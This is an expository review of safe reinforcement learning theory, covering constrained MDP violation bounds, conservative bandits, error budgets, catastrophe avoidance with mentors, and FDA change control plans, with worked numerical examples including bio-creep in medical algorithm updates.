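Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023) gave the first partial answer to the open question with a different remedy. In *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, they added a penalty that grows with the square of the excess and proved a strong bound of order $\sqrt{K}$. Their algorithm has to start by running a policy already known to be safe, and it must be given how far below the limit that policy stays. Their example is a racing car with a very slow policy that never leaves the track. If the safe policy is only half as far below the limit, this first phase may need four times as many episodes. Assuming a known safe policy is reasonable when an operator can fall back on an older version, but not when a system enters a setting where nobody has run anything safely.

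In 2024, Müller and colleagues used regularisation to remove that requirement. Their proof assumes only that some policy stays strictly below the limit (Slater's condition), and the agent doesn't need to know which one. The strong total grows no faster than about $K^{0.93}$. This was the first primal-dual algorithm with a proof that the share of seriously unsafe episodes shrinks towards zero. They tested it on small random problems with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps. The older algorithm kept exceeding the limit for as long as they ran it, while the regularised one's violations tapered off. The older algorithm had the better signed total, so an evaluator with only that figure would have chosen the less safe algorithm. They picked the settings for these tests by experiment, because the benefit took many episodes to appear with the settings from their proof.

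*Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues, October 2024) brought the strong bound down to about $\sqrt{K}$. Its algorithm replaces the sliding penalty with one that is zero when the policy is estimated to be within the limit and jumps to a fixed high value when it is not. An extra-safe episode therefore doesn't reduce the penalty for a later violation. In the example, with a penalty of 3 on each unit above the limit, the risky policy is worth $112-15=97$, the cautious one 90 and the coin toss 101, so breaking the limit is no longer the best choice.

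The high penalty must be large enough to deter the agent from the risky policy. If it were only 2, that policy would be worth 102, and the agent would prefer it. Stradi and colleagues set the penalty using the largest margin by which any policy can stay below all the limits, and their algorithm needs that margin as an input. Germano and colleagues, who study a closely related problem, call it "*extremely* unreasonable in practice" to assume that a learner knows it.

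Slater's condition fails when the limit is zero injuries, because costs cannot be negative and so no policy can stay strictly below the limit. Most of these guarantees then do not apply. Two results from 2025 do not require the condition. *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* (2025) gives an algorithm with strong violation of about $\sqrt{K}$, and Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, obtain the same rate when costs come from a fixed distribution. These results are the most relevant when no violation is acceptable, but they still allow the total violation to keep growing.

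In February 2026, Zuo and colleagues proved that the strong total can almost stop growing. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, is regularised but aims below the real limit by a safety margin that shrinks over time. The margin has to cover both the permanent error from regularisation and the errors in the agent's estimates. For a strong total, it has to do so in every episode, whereas earlier work on signed totals needed only the sum of the margins to cover the sum of the errors. The margin must therefore shrink slowly. Apart from a logarithmic factor, it falls to half its initial size by about episode 64 and to a tenth by about episode one million. The agent gives up reward for this safety. Its strong regret grows as $K^{5/6}$. Leaving out the constants, that is 100,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for $\sqrt{K}$.

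A "near-constant" bound can still be large. The proof assumes the worst possible violation in every episode up to a certain point, which depends on the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. With only five steps, this factor alone is nearly two million episodes. In experiments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, FlexDOME kept violations near zero, but Zuo and colleagues had scaled the margin down by a factor of 100,000 because the theoretical one was too conservative. The results are encouraging, but the theorem does not cover the version of the algorithm they tested.

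Later in 2026, researchers extended the bounds to larger and less artificial settings. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) obtains $\sqrt{K}$ for both regret and strong violation in linear CMDPs. In these, a short list of features describes each state and action, so the agent does not need a separate estimate for every state. The paper assumes full-information feedback, meaning that after each episode the agent learns the costs of actions it did not take. This is realistic for some pricing problems but not for medical dosing, where nobody can observe the harm an untried dose would have done.

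Other work studies learning without episodes. A robot in a simulator returns to its starting position after each attempt, but a deployed system usually continues from whatever state it has reached. *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs* (2026) proved bounds of about $T^{2/3}$ for such systems, where $T$ is the number of steps. A few months later, *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) reached a bound of about $\sqrt{T}$ for violation.

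*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026), about choosing among controllers under a safety budget, links the two kinds of total. The agent can beat the best safe policy only in rounds where it exceeds the budget, and then by at most a fixed multiple of the excess. In the running example, the multiple is 2.2 and the excess is 5, so the gain can be at most 11, which is what the risky policy gains. An operator who publishes the strong violation therefore also gives readers an upper limit on how much poor performance could be hidden in a signed regret figure.

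### Violations within an episode

Even a strong total uses each policy's expected cost, so it can miss harm that varies by chance. The coin-tossing policy has an expected cost of 10 in every episode and a strong violation of zero, while the agent that alternates between the cautious and risky policies has a strong violation of 2,500. Yet over 1,000 episodes both play the risky policy about 500 times, and the people affected would not notice any difference.

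The gap between expected and actual cost matters less when an episode covers many people. If an episode is a week of service to a million users, and the system randomizes separately for each user, chance averages out and the actual cost is close to the expected cost. If an episode is a single car journey, the expected cost can be acceptable even though some journeys end in a crash.

Costs can also cancel between the steps of an episode. Suppose an episode has ten steps and a limit of 2, or 0.2 per step on average. A robot that incurs a cost of 1 at one step and nothing at the other nine is well within the limit for the episode. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, instead compare the cost of every state the agent enters with a threshold $b$ and add up the excesses:

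$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\big(0,\;c(s_h^k)-b\big)$$

With a threshold of 0.2, that robot has a step-wise violation of 0.8. The measure would also record every risky episode of a coin-tossing agent if the risky policy led through unsafe states.

Keeping this total low requires planning ahead. A car approaching a bend too fast may still be on the road but have no action left that is sure to keep it there. The algorithm of Xiong and colleagues finds such states by working backwards. It marks the states it estimates to be unsafe, then marks any earlier state from which every action could lead to a marked one, and repeats this back to the start of the episode. The agent then chooses only among actions that, according to these estimates, cannot lead to a marked state.

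The resulting violation grows as $\sqrt{ST}$, plus a constant, where $T$ is the total number of steps. Xiong and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth in the worst case, which involves states only just over the threshold that take many visits to identify. If every unsafe state is over the threshold by a clear gap, their algorithm's total violation stops growing. This helps with gross dangers such as driving off a cliff, which are easy to recognise after the fact, although even one visit may be unacceptable. In neither case can the total be zero, because an agent that knows nothing about its surroundings must enter a dangerous state or take a dangerous action at least once to learn that it is dangerous. Avoiding that first violation takes prior knowledge, such as the trusted baseline policy that conservative bandit algorithms rely on.

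### When conditions change

Most of these proofs assume that costs and rewards follow fixed patterns. But users, traffic and diseases change, so some theorists consider the opposite extreme, in which an adversary may choose new costs for every episode. Mannor and colleagues proved in 2009 that if the comparator has to respect the limit only on average, no learner in this setting can guarantee that its regret and its violation both grow more slowly than the number of episodes. The comparator is chosen in hindsight, so it can exceed the limit early when low costs later will bring its average back down. The learner has to decide without knowing whether later costs will be low.

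One way around the result is to accept less reward. Germano and colleagues control the signed violation against an adversary, but guarantee only a fraction $\rho/(H+\rho)$ of the best reward, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode and $\rho$ is the margin by which some policy can satisfy the limits in every episode. With ten steps and a margin of 1, that is about 9%, so an operator would be unlikely to deploy a system based on this guarantee alone.

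Another approach is to measure how much conditions change. In *Learning Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Non-stationary Rewards and Constraints*, Stradi, Lunghi and colleagues (2024) prove that regret and strong violation both grow no faster than about $\sqrt{K}+C$, where $C$ is the sum, over all episodes, of how far the average costs and rewards are from one fixed reference. Suppose the average cost of a single action in a single state rises by 0.1 halfway through 10,000 episodes. Then $C$ is at least 500 for any reference, while $\sqrt{K}$ is 100, so a modest but lasting change can add more to the bound than the ordinary errors of learning do.

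The 2025 algorithm in *An Optimistic Algorithm for online CMDPS with Anytime Adversarial Constraints* keeps strong violation to about $\sqrt{K}$ even when an adversary chooses the costs. This can be consistent with the impossibility result only if the comparator has less freedom, presumably because it must stay within the limit in every episode. Two bounds with the same formula may therefore give different guarantees if their comparators differ, so the comparator is the first thing to check.

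### A square-root bound in numbers

Theorists call a total sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of episodes. The average violation per episode then falls towards zero, but the total may keep growing forever. With all constants set to 1, the bounds of about $\sqrt{K}$ and $K^{0.93}$ have the following values.

| Episodes | $\sqrt{K}$: total | $\sqrt{K}$: average | $K^{0.93}$: total | $K^{0.93}$: average |
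|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 72 | 0.72 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 5,248 | 0.52 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 380,189 | 0.38 |

The $\sqrt{K}$ and $K^{0.93}$ bounds are both sublinear, but they differ greatly in practice. Cutting the bound on the per-episode average tenfold takes 100 times as many episodes under the first and about 190 trillion times as many under the second. The 2024 $K^{0.93}$ result mattered because it showed that a strong bound was possible, though the bound itself is too loose to rely on.

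A strong total also caps the number of badly unsafe episodes. If that total is at most 1,000, then at most 1,000 episodes exceed the safety limit by 1 or more, and at most 100 exceed it by 10 or more. A signed total provides no such cap. Neither total restricts when the bad episodes happen or who is affected.

### What an evaluator can use

The constants that the table leaves out often determine whether a bound is informative. For OptCMDP, the main term in the bound of Efroni and colleagues is $\sqrt{SNH^4K}$, where $N$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. With 20 states, any of which can follow any other, and 5 steps per episode, this is $500\sqrt{K}$. Each step costs at most 1, so no episode can exceed its limit by more than 5, and the total over $K$ episodes is at most $5K$ whatever the algorithm does. The bound is lower than this only after 10,000 episodes,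 and later still with the logarithms and smaller terms included. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, it would take ten billion episodes. Algorithms usually do much better than their bounds, so a bound is poor evidence of how much harm to expect.

The bounds also assume that the agent receives a number for the cost of each action it takes, possibly noisy but correct on average. A chatbot's operator relies on automated graders, complaints and press reports, which miss some harms and exaggerate others. Suppose a grader detects only half of the harm. The proofs would still hold for the measured cost, but an agent that learns to keep that cost at the limit of 10 would have a true cost of 20. Its measured strong violation would approach zero while its true strong violation grew by 10 in every episode.

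An evaluator should also find out which policies a guarantee covers. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) prove that a regularised algorithm ends with a single policy that is close to both optimal and safe, even in large state spaces. They argue that this is the natural goal because people deploy one policy, not an average of all the policies from training. But an adapting system also acts on its earlier policies, which such a guarantee doesn't cover.

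The growth rate is the easiest part of the theory to apply to a real system, because an evaluator can check it without knowing any constants. If the strong total grows as a square root, four times as many episodes should only double it. A total of 1,000 after 10,000 episodes should be about 2,000 after 40,000, and a total near 4,000 would suggest that the system is not getting any safer. The check can mislead because growth can slow early on and then become linear. In the simulations by Müller and colleagues, the strong totals of the older algorithms seemed to be levelling off, and only the plot of each episode's cost showed oscillations that were not dying down. Developers who report a total should therefore also publish the cost of each episode or version.

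## Violation budgets and harms that cannot be undone

Most regret bounds limit how fast violations accumulate but let the total grow forever. A violation budget is stricter because it sets an allowance in advance that the system has to stay within at every moment. If the limit applied only at the end, a learner could exceed it early and make up for it later, so the most harm would occur when it had learned the least.

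### Conservative bandits

Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, turned this idea into an algorithm. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees the reward only of the one it picked. Their example is Zonlex, a fictional company that wants to try new versions of its landing page but cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point. The current page is the default option, whose reward Zonlex knows from experience. If $\mu_0$ is the default's expected reward, $r_s$ is the expected reward of the option chosen in round $s$, and $\alpha$ is the fraction the company will risk, the learner must satisfy

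$$r_1+r_2+\cdots+r_t \ge (1-\alpha)\,t\,\mu_0 \quad \text{in every round } t$$

The budget is the left side minus the right side. Playing the default for one round adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to it, and playing any option that earns less than $(1-\alpha)\mu_0$ reduces it.

In each round, the learner finds the option with the highest plausible reward, then calculates the lowest plausible value of the budget if it plays that option. If this value is zero or more, it plays that option. Otherwise it plays the default.

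Suppose the default earns 10 per round and $\alpha$ is 0.2, so the learner must average at least 8. Two new options, A and B, could each earn anything from 0 to 20, and one trial reveals an option's reward exactly. An untested option might earn nothing, which would take 8 from the budget, so the learner can try one only when the budget is at least 8.

| Round | Budget before | Choice | Reward | Budget after |
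|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Default | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | Default | 10 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | Default | 10 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | Default | 10 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | A, untested | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 4 | Default | 10 | 6 |
| 7 | 6 | Default | 10 | 8 |
| 8 | 8 | B, untested | 13 | 13 |
| 9 | 13 | B | 13 | 18 |
| 10 | 18 | B | 13 | 23 |

In round 6 the learner would try B if the budget allowed it, but the budget would fall to −4 if B earned nothing. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, the learner could not have tried anything new until round 10. Real rewards are noisy, so one trial is weak evidence of an option's average reward, and the guarantee holds only with high probability. The guarantee also covers expected rewards, whereas *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) constrains the reward the learner actually receives.

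The learner ends with a budget of 23, enough to try two more options even if both earn nothing. This budget is a signed total in which good performance can offset later harm but not earlier harm. The agent from the previous section that alternates between cautious and risky episodes would therefore pass if it started with a cautious one, which is acceptable when the losses are revenue but not when they are injuries.

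Caution also increases regret. The simplest safe strategy is to play the default until the budget covers everything that exploration could lose, before exploring at all. Wu and colleagues show that this strategy multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, while their algorithm only adds a term proportional to $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$. They prove that added regret of about this size is unavoidable in the worst case. In their simulations, a rival algorithm that had to meet the constraint only in the last round did very well on regret, but only because it explored early and broke the constraint in those rounds.

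A company can use the same logic to release an update gradually. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, fix a budget for the harm an update is allowed to do during testing. At each stage, their algorithm uses the results so far to choose how many users get the update, while keeping the probability of exhausting the budget low.

### Error budgets in software

Software engineers already use violation budgets to decide when to release updates. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on keeping the company's services reliable, describes a quarterly error budget. Product managers set a target, such as answering 99.999% of queries successfully, which leaves 0.001% that may fail. A monitoring system counts the failures. A fault that affects 0.0002% of the quarter's queries uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions until the budget runs out. Releases then stop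 while engineers make the service more reliable. The budget settles a recurring argument between developers, whose managers judge them on speed, and reliability engineers, whose managers judge them on how rarely the service fails.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes an error budget for an online game. If the game receives a million requests in four weeks and its target is for 99.9% to succeed, 1,000 may fail. If more fail, the team halts every change except security fixes and repairs to the most urgent bugs. The policy restricts changes because they cause roughly 70% of outages.

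The conservative bandit checks before each action that even the worst outcome would stay within its budget, but this policy reacts only after the budget is used up. If the game's requests arrive evenly and a bad release makes half of them fail, the 1,000 allowed errors would be used up in about 80 minutes. A ban on further releases would not help, because the harmful version would already be running. Google also mentions slowing releases or rolling them back when the budget is nearly used up, which is closer to the bandit's return to its default. Google Cloud (2018) describes a freeze on new features as a possible last resort. If a system learns from its users, the operator would have to stop the learning as well as the releases.

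The way a budget resets affects how much harm it permits, and when the harm is to people, each reset is a decision to permit more of it. A quarterly budget resets on a fixed date, so a team could use one full allowance in the last week of March and another in the first week of April. Thurgood's policy covers a rolling four-week window, so both bursts would count together. The budget in conservative bandits never resets.

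Who sets the allowance also matters. At Google, a team struggling to launch features may choose to loosen its target, and under Thurgood's policy the chief technology officer settles disputes about the calculation. Leaving these decisions to the company is reasonable when an error means someone has to reload a page. But a developer whose product can injure people has an interest in a generous allowance, so someone else should set it. For example, a regulator might cap the rate of wrongly approved updates to a medical algorithm.

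### The objection that budgets license harm

A budget can also encourage people to spend it. Google treats its reliability target as "both a minimum and a maximum", because exceeding it by much would waste opportunities to add features. Google's *Service Level Objectives* notes that Chubby, an internal service that many of the company's other systems rely on, failed so rarely that its users came to expect more reliability than it really had. Engineers now shut it down on purpose in any quarter when real failures have not reduced its availability to the target. This is sensible for Chubby, because planned outages expose systems that could not cope without it. But nobody should deliberately use up the rest of a budget when the failures it counts are injuries to people, such as hospital patients.

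*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which spending the whole budget is optimal. An agent may incur at most $\Delta$ units of damage. Each move to the left earns a reward and causes one unit of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. The best policy is to move left $\Delta$ times and then right.

The objection therefore holds for any budget that doesn't penalize harm below the cap. Removing the cap would let this agent keep moving left for as long as it could, so a better remedy is to keep the cap and also penalize every unit of damage. If the penalty is larger than the reward for moving left, the agent goes right immediately. For a company, this would mean compensating everyone it injures, including people whose injuries fall within its allowance.

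### Constraints that must hold every time

Castellano, Min and colleagues require the agent to stay within its budget with probability one, not just on average. Theorists call this an almost-sure constraint. To satisfy it, the agent needs to know the smallest budget that makes each action safe. Let $k^*(s,a)$ be that budget for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $d(s,a,s')$ be 1 if moving to state $s'$ could cause damage and 0 otherwise. Then

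$$k^*(s,a)=\max_{s'}\Big[d(s,a,s')+\min_{a'}k^*(s',a')\Big]$$

where the maximum covers every state that could follow. The agent therefore assumes the worst about what happens next and the best about its own later choices. With 3 units left, it considers only actions that need 3 or fewer. To calculate these numbers, it has to know, at least approximately, which states can follow which and where damage can occur.

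An agent without this knowledge can gain it by causing damage. In Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada's *Assured RL* (2020), the budget is zero and a separate signal indicates when the agent has caused damage. The agent never repeats a damaging action in the same state. It also works backwards from states with no safe action left, as Xiong and colleagues' algorithm does.

They tested this in a small maze where hitting a wall counted as damage, running 1,000 copies of each agent. Their agents learned the route about as fast as agents using a standard algorithm. The standard agents kept hitting walls because they sometimes chose actions at random, including ones they had already learned were bad, while the new agents' total violations levelled off. That total has to level off because each action can cause damage only once in each state. With 20 states and 5 actions, an agent can do at most 100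 units of damage, however long it runs.

The maze suits this method because it has few states and the walls never move. On a road, almost any action has a tiny chance of ending in a crash, so the agent would eventually rule out every action. A car also never meets exactly the same situation twice, so a ban on an action in one situation would not cover the next.

*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves that an agent that starts with a known strictly safe policy can achieve zero violation even during training, with a probability as close to one as its designer chooses. Its regret still grows only roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. If a strictly safe policy exists but the agent doesn't know it, the paper guarantees only that total violation stays bounded.

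"Zero violation" is weaker than it sounds. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that such results generally rely on a known margin of safety and a limit on how bad any one step can be, which together let the agent explore with some known probability. Suppose the safe policy has an expected cost of 5, the limit is 10, and nothing can cost more than 105. The agent can then try an untested policy in one episode out of 20, because

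$$0.95\times 5+0.05\times 105=10$$

A system can try an untested policy in one episode in 20 without its expected harm ever exceeding the limit, yet each of those episodes could be a disaster. If the possible harm has no upper bound, no nonzero probability of trying the untested policy is small enough to guarantee that expected harm stays within the limit.

### Why sums fail when one event ends everything

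Adding up losses assumes that later performance can make up for an earlier mistake. Suppose a system starts in round 2, and its chance of causing a catastrophe in round $t$ is $1/t$. After a million rounds its average chance per round is about 0.000013 and still falling, so by the usual standard it is a no-regret learner. But the probability that it has got that far without a catastrophe is

$$\prod_{t=2}^{T}\Big(1-\frac{1}{t}\Big)=\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdots\frac{T-1}{T}=\frac1T$$

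which is one in a million.

A running total of violations can make a catastrophe look like an improvement. A robot that has destroyed itself commits no more violations, so its total stops growing and its average falls.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore multiply instead of adding. They define a catastrophe as any irreparable harm, including a serious medical error or a crash. The payoff $q_t$ in round $t$ is the chance that the agent's action avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is then the chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Regret is how far the agent's chance falls short of that of a mentor, such as a human doctor who supervises an AI one:

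$$R_T=(m_1 m_2\cdots m_T)-(q_1 q_2\cdots q_T)$$

Here $m_t$ is the payoff the mentor's action would have had in the same situation. The agent never sees the payoffs, since in real life one can observe whether a disaster happened but not how likely it was. It learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it what to do in the current situation. The aim is for total regret, not just average regret, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows, while the agent asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds.

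### What a mentor makes possible

The agent can learn from the mentor's answers only if they carry over to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization": an action the mentor would take in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one, and the possible loss grows at most in proportion to the distance between the two situations.

Even this is not enough in general. They prove that any algorithm that asks the mentor in a shrinking share of rounds can face a case where its regret approaches 1, so the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. They construct this case by dividing the possible situations into many small sections and choosing the safe action in each one independently. An answer about one section reveals nothing about the others, so the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess carries only a small risk,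 but the agent makes enough of them for catastrophe to become nearly certain.

The positive result requires the mentor's behaviour to belong to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy and normally picks one at random according to those weights. In a random sample of rounds, it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that disagree, which keeps the number of mistakes low. It also queries the mentor when it is about to take an action and the current situation is too far from every stored example of the mentor taking that action. It stores the answers to these extra queries without changing the weights, and the queries keep each mistake from being too dangerous.

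With $n$ features describing each situation, regret falls roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of requests for help grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. If we ignore constants and logarithms, an agent with one feature would have a regret bound of 0.01 after a million rounds and would ask for help 100,000 times. With ten features, the bound would be 0.52 and the agent would ask about 720,000 times. The theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle, but these rates are far too slow for a system that has to consider hundreds of features.

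The guarantee is also limited by how safe the mentor is. If the mentor is bound to cause a catastrophe eventually, an agent that does the same has no regret. Plaut and colleagues reply that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Local generalization is the harder assumption to check. For example, two prescriptions that differ by one decimal point look very similar, but one may be lethal when the other is not.

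### Later work on irreversible harm

The 2024 model rewards only avoiding catastrophe, so it does not measure whether the agent is useful. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extended it to agents that also seek reward, in a world where actions can have permanent effects and nobody resets the agent. They illustrate the difficulty with a "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying one or asking a mentor. They prove that the agent's average shortfall against the mentor and how often it asks for help can both fall to zero.

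The comparator starts where the agent started and then follows its own path. Some earlier work compared the agent only with the best it could have done from the state it had reached. By that standard, an agent in Hell does nothing wrong, because none of its actions there make any difference.

Liaw and Plaut consider an agent with no mentor that can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns zero, while acting earns at most 1 but could lose any amount. They assume that the policy works well in familiar situations and that its reward changes gradually as situations become less familiar. Under some distributions of situations, an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. If every situation is very unfamiliar, no algorithm can safely learn when to act, so the agent should always abstain. Their algorithm acts only in situations that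 are familiar enough, and stops acting where the evidence shows that it is harmful. These results depend on abstaining being safe, which it would not be for a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) studies robots that learn without anyone resetting them to their starting conditions. Its safety shield estimates the probability that the robot could still return to those conditions after an action, and lets the robot continue its task only while that probability is high enough. The shield learns to make this estimate partly from labels that mark states from which the robot cannot return. A simulator can supply these labels easily, but collecting them on a physical robot might require letting it get stuck.

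### Which harms can share a budget

Whether an operator can undo a harm is a good starting point for deciding how to limit it. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts the actions of AI agents that use software tools into five classes. Under its suggested policy, an agent may act freely if it can restore the previous state exactly. If it can compensate for the effects at a known and limited cost, it may draw on a pre-approved budget. If recovery would be hard, it must ask for approval each time. It may never take an irreversible action on its own.

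Sorting tools by whether their effects can be undone is uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools and labelled 115 of them irreversible. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the labels with an AI's help, only 75 of the new ratings matched the originals, and 67 were more severe. Their classifier treats an unrecognised tool as irreversible, which is the right default when a wrong guess could cause permanent harm. Undoing an action can also do damage. In their experiments, restoring a file from a saved copy erased whatever other people had added since.

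A harm that someone can compensate may still be serious, so reversibility alone doesn't determine which harms should share a budget. Harms should share one only if they are similar in severity and no single event can do unlimited damage. Failed page loads and clumsy answers meet both conditions, but leaks and deaths do not. If deaths and rude answers shared a budget, a fall in rude answers could make room for another death. Google makes a similar distinction for an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers fix the fault while the app keeps running, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, taking the whole service down would be appropriate.

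A separate prohibition can cover deliberate acts, such as publishing private data or deleting the only copy of a file without a person's approval, but not every risk of death, because no car can reduce that risk to zero. If each trip has a one in a billion chance of killing someone, the chance of at least one death in a billion trips is 63%. The product objective would count only the first death, which makes sense only when nothing continues after it. A fleet keeps driving after a fatal crash, so its operator needs a separate count of deaths, with a limit that good performance elsewhere cannot raise.

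## Medical algorithms: approving one update after another

A regulator that reviews updates to medical software will sometimes approve a bad one, and statisticians have worked out how to set a limit on these mistakes. They were responding to a problem at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medical devices companies may sell. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) explain that the FDA historically approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval. A locked algorithm cannot learn from the patients it is used on after release, who may be more typical than those in its training data.

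### What a change control plan allows

A company that wanted to change an approved device significantly generally had to apply to the FDA again. In 2019 the agency proposed letting companies describe their planned changes in advance, and in 2022 Congress wrote the idea into law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA gave the details in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), final guidance issued in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025. The reissued version is still meant to let a maker with an approved plan update its device without a new application for each change the plan covers, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

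A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists each specific change and the performance it should achieve. The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the algorithm, test it and release the update, with pass marks set in advance. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together. The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from its authorized plan, its device generally becomes illegal to sell.

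In one hypothetical FDA example, software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Under its plan, the maker may retrain the software to reduce false alarms, as long as it still detects nearly as many real emergencies as the original did. If the retrained version can also predict emergencies before they begin, the maker must make a new submission before advertising this. In another example, the maker of software that analyses skin lesions may add new smartphones whose cameras meet a stated standard, but it may not add heat-sensing cameras or offer a version directly to patients. In general, a plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, and use in a subgroup of the patients for whom the FDA already authorized the device, but it cannot give the device a new purpose.

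The guidance also covers continuous learning, in which software updates the algorithm automatically. The plan has to specify which updates are automatic, how often they will happen, and whether every hospital gets the same one. The FDA says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic updates, suggests that makers limit how far these updates can go, and asks them to discuss their ideas with the agency first. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that this case-by-case advice could be inconsistent and might discourage some companies. Harm is harder to add up when updates differ between hospitals, because each hospital then has its own series of versions with its own harm rates.

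Other regulators have adopted similar plans. IMDRF (2026), a document from an international forum of device regulators, describes one for medical software in general. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act exempts changes that a provider defined at the first assessment.

Few makers use predetermined change control plans so far. Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, searched FDA databases for AI devices authorized from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that they found 794, of which 43 (5.4%) had a plan. Another survey, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorized in 2024 (16.7%). The two figures are hard to reconcile, but on either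 count most devices have no plan. *AEGIS*, a paper on overseeing medical AI after approval, notes that more than 1,500 devices had FDA authorization by June 2026, but that devices on the market are generally still locked.

Fibresolve, which helps diagnose the lung disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is one device that has changed under a plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports that the update had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original device. The maker also compared the two versions within subgroups of patients to confirm that the new one was not appreciably worse for any of them. The protection such tests give depends on what "appreciably worse" means and which earlier version the maker compares the update with.

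### How small losses add up

Feng and colleagues studied what rule should decide whether an update goes ahead, a question the FDA's 2019 proposal had left open. They measure an algorithm by its sensitivity, the share of patients with a condition whom it flags, and its specificity, the share of patients without the condition whom it clears. ContaCT, which looks for blocked arteries in brain scans, had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89% when its maker tested it, so it missed 13 of every 100 real blockages and raised a false alarm on 11 of every 100 scans without one.

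An update may improve one of these figures and slightly worsen the other. Requiring every figure to improve would block many useful updates, so Feng and colleagues allow each figure to fall by up to a fixed amount, the non-inferiority margin. If $m_k(f)$ is the score of version $f$ on measure $k$ and $\epsilon_k$ is the margin, version $f'$ is an acceptable update to $f$ when

$$m_k(f') \ge m_k(f)-\epsilon_k \;\text{ for every } k, \qquad m_k(f')>m_k(f)\;\text{ for at least one } k$$

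The second condition matters because companies sometimes change a product only for commercial reasons. Drug makers have used trivial changes to extend patents and to keep rivals from comparing their products against a stable target. Nobody knows the true scores, so the acceptability test is statistical. It treats the update as unacceptable until patient data show otherwise.

Suppose an algorithm starts with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and the margin is 5 points. The company proposes ten updates, each of which lowers sensitivity by 2 points and raises specificity by 0.2 points. Between one update and the next, the algorithm is used on 10,000 patients, of whom 1,000 have the disease. To keep the example simple, the tests measure each version without error.

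| Update | Sensitivity | Loss against the current version | Loss against the original | Missed cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | – | – | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 2 points | 2 points | 120 |
| 2 | 86% | 2 points | 4 points | 140 |
| 3 | 84% | 2 points | 6 points | 160 |
| 5 | 80% | 2 points | 10 points | 200 |
| 10 | 70% | 2 points | 20 points | 300 |

If the regulator compares each update with the version in use, all ten pass, and the algorithm ends up missing three times as many cases as it did at the start. Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. They first noticed it in trials that tested each new drug against the last one to pass. The danger is greater in software because a company can propose a new version every month.

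Over the ten versions, the algorithm misses 1,100 more cases than the original would have. This difference is its regret relative to the original. It also raises 990 fewer false alarms. Few doctors would accept that trade for a suspected stroke, and no one ever had to decide on it as a whole.

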